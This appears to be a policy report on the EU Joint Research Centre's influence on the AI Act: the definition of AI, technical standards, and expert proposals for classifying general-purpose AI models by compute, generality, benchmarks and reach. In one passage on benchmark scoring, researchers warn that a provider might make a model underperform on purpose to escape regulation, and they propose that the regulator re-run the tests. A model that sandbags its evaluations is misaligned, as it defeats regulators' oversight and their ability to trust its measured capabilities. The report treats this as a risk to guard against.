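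Later in 2021, the JRC's *AI Watch. Defining Artificial Intelligence 2.0* incorporated the legal definition from the AI Act proposal but kept the taxonomy and keywords for monitoring. The researchers still saw a need for an operational definition to mark the limits of what AI Watch studied.

The list of techniques was controversial during the negotiations. A broad definition risked covering ordinary software, while a narrow one could miss new methods. In 2022 the Council dropped the statistical methods and kept machine learning and the logic- and knowledge-based approaches. In 2023 the Parliament dropped the whole list and moved closer to the OECD's wording.

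The OECD then revised its own definition on 8 November 2023, a month before the political agreement. CR-online's *OECD updates definition of Artificial Intelligence* reported that the EU was expected to adopt the new version, and the final Act follows it closely. The Act defines an AI system as a "machine-based system" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy and may adapt after deployment. For explicit or implicit objectives, it "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" that can influence physical or virtual environments. The final text drops the list of techniques, the word "software" and the condition that people must define the objectives. It restores adaptation, which the expert group had included in 2019, but uses the OECD's wording.

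An independent study, *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026), reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. It found that most definitions in regulations and standards derive from the OECD's work, and that many go back further to a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. The expert group's definition also reflects that book's idea of a rational system. Because so many definitions share these origins, similar wording is poor evidence that one body influenced another.

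The JRC's help with the other terms is equally hard to establish. Sun and colleagues cite a 2025 paper in which David Fernández-Llorca, who co-wrote the JRC's 2026 brief, and others analyse the terms "AI system", "general-purpose AI system", "foundation model" and "generative AI". The paper confirms that a JRC researcher worked on these terms, but it appeared after the Act became law, so it does not establish what he told the negotiators.

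### Technical standards

The JRC may have more influence on the details of how companies comply. For example, the Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust but leaves the methods and tests largely to technical standards. Once the Commission has accepted a "harmonised" standard, regulators presume that a company following it meets the corresponding legal requirement. A technical choice in a standard can therefore matter as much to an engineer as the wording of the law.

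In the impact assessment, the Commission warned that existing international standards might conflict with EU law, for instance on data protection or discrimination. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC drew up a plan for new standards, and in 2023 the JRC published *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan in support of the AI Act*. The Parliament and the Council were still negotiating, so the researchers could advise on the standards before the Act's requirements were final.

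Work on standards is a more plausible route for JRC influence than the definition of AI, because it is specialised and few politicians follow it. Any effect would appear in the finished standards, but King & Spalding noted in April 2026 that these were still incomplete, well past their original delivery dates. The JRC says its research on standards reduces effort and uncertainty, particularly for small companies, but this will be difficult to confirm until companies have standards to follow.

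### Visibility and access

The expert group was much more visible than the JRC. Its discussions were confidential, but DG CONNECT had to publish the members' names, as well as agendas, minutes and written submissions. Journalists could therefore look up the members and ask about their employers. The group also consulted the European AI Alliance, an online forum with more than 4,000 members, and over 350 organisations tested its checklist. EUobserver's investigation of the group does not mention the JRC, whose part in the drafting has attracted no comparable scrutiny.

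The JRC had better access to drafts of the AI Act than the expert group did. The group's mandate was to make recommendations, and that mandate ended nine months before the Commission published its proposal. The group as a whole never commented on the legal text, although individual members continued to advise or lobby. JRC researchers, as Commission staff, could advise throughout the negotiations, so the public record probably understates their influence relative to the group's.

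The difference in timing matters most for general-purpose AI models. The 2021 proposal contained no rules for these models. Negotiators added the rules after the expert group had disbanded, so of the two bodies, only the JRC could advise on them.

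## What has the JRC done for the AI Office on general-purpose AI models?

To apply the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, the AI Office has to measure how general and capable a model is. Under Article 3, a general-purpose model must display "significant generality" and be competent at many different tasks, but the article sets no test for either. Some of these models also have "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Companies that put models with such capabilities on the EU market, called providers, must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattacks.

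Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model has high-impact capabilities if its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Under Article 52, a provider has two weeks to notify the Commission after its model meets the threshold, or after learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The EU AI Act's *Annex XIII* lists the criteria, including the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the data and the compute. The Austrian regulator RTR explains that they also include benchmark results and reach. A model counts as having a high impact on the EU market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it, but most of the criteria have no numerical threshold. The EU AI Act's *Recital 111*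 calls for a methodology for classifying models, which still had to be written.

### The 2024 study and the expert pool

The JRC began this work soon after the political agreement on the AI Act in December 2023, with an internal study of the technical points that needed clarifying. Two outside experts, José Hernández-Orallo and Jaime Sevilla, wrote it with Emilia Gómez and David Fernández-Llorca of the JRC. In their 2024 report, they gave preliminary findings on compute, generality, capabilities and systemic risk, and concluded that the subject needed more research.

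From September 2024 to June 2025, the JRC ran a pool of 15 outside experts in close collaboration with the AI Office. It announced the six resulting reports on 14 October 2025. Thirteen outside authors, including Hernández-Orallo and Sevilla, wrote them. JRC staff edited the reports and the AI Office commented on them, but each report carries a note that it gives its authors' opinions, not the position of the Commission or the editors.

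By then officials had completed the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), dated 18 July. The guidelines do not bind companies, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. In the introduction, the Commission says it took into account input from the JRC's pool, other experts and a public consultation. This is better evidence of influence than anything in the public record on the drafting of the Act, because the Commission credits the JRC's project by name. It does not specify which advice officials took. The table compares the two sets of texts.

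| Subject | Proposal in the experts' reports | Commission guidelines, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Report two estimates; raise the systemic risk threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP | Providers choose the method; the threshold remains 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Generality | Test models in four cognitive domains | More than 10²³ FLOP, and able to generate language, or images or video from text |
| Modified models | Measure the change in behaviour | More than a third of the original training compute |
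| High-impact capabilities | Combine benchmark results into one score | Benchmark results can support a provider's case for an exception |
| Safety benchmarks | Test for specific dangers as well as capabilities | No safety benchmarks for classification |
| Reach | Count direct users every month | No method for measuring reach |

### Training compute

Compute appeals to regulators because a company can estimate it before training begins. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to do this. One starts from the hardware and multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and the training time. For example, 10,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of that speed for 30 days, perform about 10²⁵ operations.

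The other estimate starts from the model. A common rule of thumb for language models is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data, then by six. One billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens give 9 × 10²² FLOP. Erben and colleagues wanted providers to report both estimates so that the regulator could check one against the other. The Commission lets providers use any method they believe is accurate to within 30%.

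The two texts are closest on which computation to count. Erben and colleagues recommend including all computation that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters, with specific exclusions. The Commission's rule is very similar. If a developer generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, but compute for safety tests and failed experiments is excluded. The experts may well have shaped this part, although recital 111 already required providers to count compute used for synthetic data and for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model.

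The Commission took up only part of the advice on notification. Erben and colleagues proposed a first notice three to four weeks before training, a fuller one after training and another once the model was final. The Commission did not adopt these three stages, but it expects providers to estimate their compute before the main training run and to notify it within two weeks if the estimate meets the threshold.

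The experts' most consequential recommendation was to raise the threshold for systemic risk tenfold, to 10²⁶ FLOP. They argued that the current threshold would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that regulators should concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced. They also acknowledge a case for lowering it, since developers can reach the same capabilities with less compute as algorithms improve. The choice depends on whether the EU wants to monitor the most advanced models or every model above a fixed level of capability.

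Guidelines cannot change the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, because the Act requires a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, to amend it. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

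### Generality

The Commission's basic definition of a general-purpose model uses a test that companies can apply with simple arithmetic. Recital 98 of the Act suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data is general enough. The Commission converted this into a training compute of 10²³ FLOP, which it considers typical for a model of that size. The consultation draft had suggested 10²² FLOP, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised the figure because several of the small models used to set it came from academic and non-profit researchers, and it thought them unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover.

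Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, would test what a model can do. They drew up a list of 14 cognitive abilities from psychology and AI research, and reduced it to four domains to save work:

- attention and search
- comprehension and compositional expression
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning

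Their procedure, Annotated Demand Levels (ADeLe), labels each test question by how much of an ability it requires. Testers then find how difficult the questions can get before the model starts to fail, which gives its level in each domain.

The levels must still be turned into a yes-or-no answer, which can depend on how they are averaged. Suppose a model reaches level 4 in three domains and level 1 in the fourth. The ordinary average is 3.25, but the harmonic mean, which gives more weight to low scores, is about 2.3. With a pass mark of 3, the model counts as general-purpose under the ordinary average but not under the harmonic mean. Burden and colleagues show the effect of such choices but leave the formula and the pass mark to policymakers.

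Their tests are closer to the legal definition, but the Commission's are much easier to apply. The Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy" and accepts that some models above its threshold are not general-purpose and some below it are. For example, a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if its developer used 10²⁴ FLOP to train it. The guidelines do not explain how to measure generality in borderline cases, and the ADeLe procedure could help with this. The Commission says it may consider benchmarks for this purpose in future.

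### A modified model, by two methods

Companies often adapt models that others have built. The AI Office has to know when the adapting company becomes a provider with duties of its own.

Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, propose comparing behaviour before and after the change. They measure the original and the altered model in the same four domains and add up the differences, ignoring whether each is a gain or a loss:

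d = |C₁ − C₁′| + |C₂ − C₂′| + |C₃ − C₃′| + |C₄ − C₄′|

Here C is the original model's level in a domain and C′ is the altered model's. If d exceeds a threshold, the regulator could treat the altered model as new. The researchers set no threshold and consider choosing one mainly a policy decision.

The Commission instead uses compute to decide when a company that modifies a model becomes its provider. This happens when the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. The company's duties then cover only the modification, but if the original model posed systemic risk, the company also takes on the systemic risk duties for the modified model.

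A hypothetical case shows how far the methods can diverge. A developer trains a model with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and it reaches levels 3, 4, 3 and 3. Two firms then modify it:

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the modification | 6 × 10²² FLOP | 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Share of the original compute | 2% | 40% |
| New levels | 3, 4, 4, 5 | 3, 4, 3, 3.2 |
| Change in behaviour (d) | 3 | 0.2 |
| New provider under the guidelines? | No | Yes |
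| New model if the regulator sets the limit for d at 1? | Yes | No |

Under the guidelines, if Firm A does not know the compute used to train the original model and cannot estimate it, the Commission instead sets the threshold at a third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²². Firm A has used more than that, so the same modification now makes it a provider.

Pacchiardi and colleagues listed compute among several possible proxies for changes in a model's behaviour, along with cost and the amount of data, but wanted experiments first to establish how well each one predicts those changes. Some methods of fine-tuning achieve more than others with the same compute, and removing a skill is much easier than adding one. The Commission bases its one-third rule on an "expectation" that so much extra training will change a model significantly, and cites no experiments. It admits that few modifications may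 currently meet the criterion, which it calls "primarily forward-looking".

The two texts also differ on developers who modify their own models. Pacchiardi and colleagues would apply the same behavioural test regardless of who makes the change. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, so even a much more capable version does not count as new. The provider must still keep its documentation up to date and assess systemic risks throughout the model's life.

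The researchers also considered a measure that compares two models' answers question by question and corrects for chance. If the models agree on 80% of the questions and chance alone would produce 60%, the score is (0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5, where 1 means complete agreement. They preferred the four domains because the agreement score depends more on which questions the testers choose.

### Capabilities, dangers and reach

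The remaining three reports deal with systemic risk. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) combines several benchmarks into one score. Hobbhahn and colleagues calculated each benchmark's weight from the results of more than 30 models on four benchmarks. They used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted mix of results that best captures the differences between models. The table applies their weights to a hypothetical model.

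| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight | Correct answers | Weight × result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-diamond | Very hard expert questions | 3.27 | 50% | 1.64 |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 2.60 | 70% | 1.82 |
| MATH-level-5 | Mathematics | 2.30 | 60% | 1.38 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 1.98 | 90% | 1.78 |

The last column adds up to 6.62. Subtracting the formula's constant, 5.25, gives the model a score of about 1.37. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o as their example of a borderline model. Its results put the threshold at 0.99, so the hypothetical model would have high-impact capabilities.

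Testing would stop early for weak models to save money. In the researchers' example, a model that scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests. They recommended updating the benchmarks and the threshold every six months, and GPT-4o is now much too old to represent the most advanced models. Because a provider might deliberately do badly to escape regulation, the researchers suggested that the regulator repeat the tests and that its results prevail if they are substantially better.

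The Commission accepts that the standard for "high-impact" changes over time and will consider benchmark scores when a provider contests its model's classification. It has not adopted the formula, a list of benchmarks or a reference model in the guidelines.

A capable model is not necessarily dangerous, and a weaker model can still help someone mount a cyberattack. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) therefore recommends combining capability tests with tests for particular harms, such as help with biological weapons. Only models above a capability threshold, or intended for high-risk uses, would undergo the expensive tests. Vanschoren concedes that safety benchmarks are less mature than capability benchmarks and still depend on people probing models for weaknesses. This made it reasonable for the Commission to leave safety benchmarks out of the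 classification rules in 2025.

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) argues that reach matters because it can magnify bias. A slight political slant in a chatbot's answers may do little to one person but could shift public debate if millions use it. The paper defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. Companies with many users would report monthly figures for each model, covering their own apps and the interfaces through which other software connects to it. People who only read AI-generated text would not count, since almost everyone online does.

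The researchers warned that a criterion based on reach alone would cover more companies and could distract from the most capable models. They also left open whether the Act allows the Commission to demand such reports. The guidelines concentrate on capabilities, so the AI Office still has no published method for measuring reach, which Annex XIII requires it to consider.

### How much testing is enough?

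JRC and AI Office staff have also published research together. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), published in *Science*, had nine authors from the AI Office and two from the JRC. It deals with proportionality, the principle of EU law that a regulator must not do more than its objective requires. Evaluations of advanced models have to produce useful information about risk without overburdening providers, and the paper calls for scientific methods to strike that balance. Hobbhahn et al. and Vanschoren had applied the same idea by reserving the most expensive tests for some models. The authorship suggests that the AI Office now has its own researchers who can lead such work, with the JRC as a partner.

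The JRC has also been examining the tests themselves. Maria Eriksson, who helped to edit two of the six reports, was the first author of the JRC's 2025 review, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, with Gómez, Fernández-Llorca and others. Hobbhahn and colleagues refer readers to the review when they warn that regulators should choose benchmarks with care. Among the benchmarks they selected, they suspected that HumanEval could no longer distinguish between the best models and that some GPQA-diamond questions had wrong answers or none, and a legal threshold based on such tests would have the same faults.

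### The Code of Practice and the Scientific Panel

The JRC's pool of experts worked mainly on which models the rules should cover. Another group of independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out what providers can do to comply. The European Commission received the code on 10 July 2025, according to its *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

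The Code is voluntary, but signing it has advantages. For signatories, the European Commission will focus on checking that they keep to the Code, and it may take their commitments into account when setting a fine. Other providers must show by different means that they comply with the AI Act, and can expect more requests for information. The drafters of the Code therefore had a more direct effect on companies' daily work than the JRC's experts did. The drafters' priorities also differed from those of some JRC experts. Röttger and colleagues found that the four main risks in the third draft all came from advanced capabilities rather than reach.

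The Scientific Panel has a stronger legal position than either group. Its 60 independent experts, appointed in 2026, can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model. The Commission may then designate the model as posing systemic risk, which it can also do on its own initiative. The Act's articles on classification give the JRC no comparable role. The JRC's pool resembled a temporary scientific panel and finished its work before the Scientific Panel existed.

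The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Through the AI Office, it can demand information, evaluate models, require providers to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

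The JRC has the kind of technical staff needed to evaluate a model, and the AI Office's founding decision names ECAT as a partner for this work. However, the Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts, including members of the Scientific Panel, to carry out evaluations. It is not clear whether JRC or ECAT staff have worked on an enforcement case under these powers.
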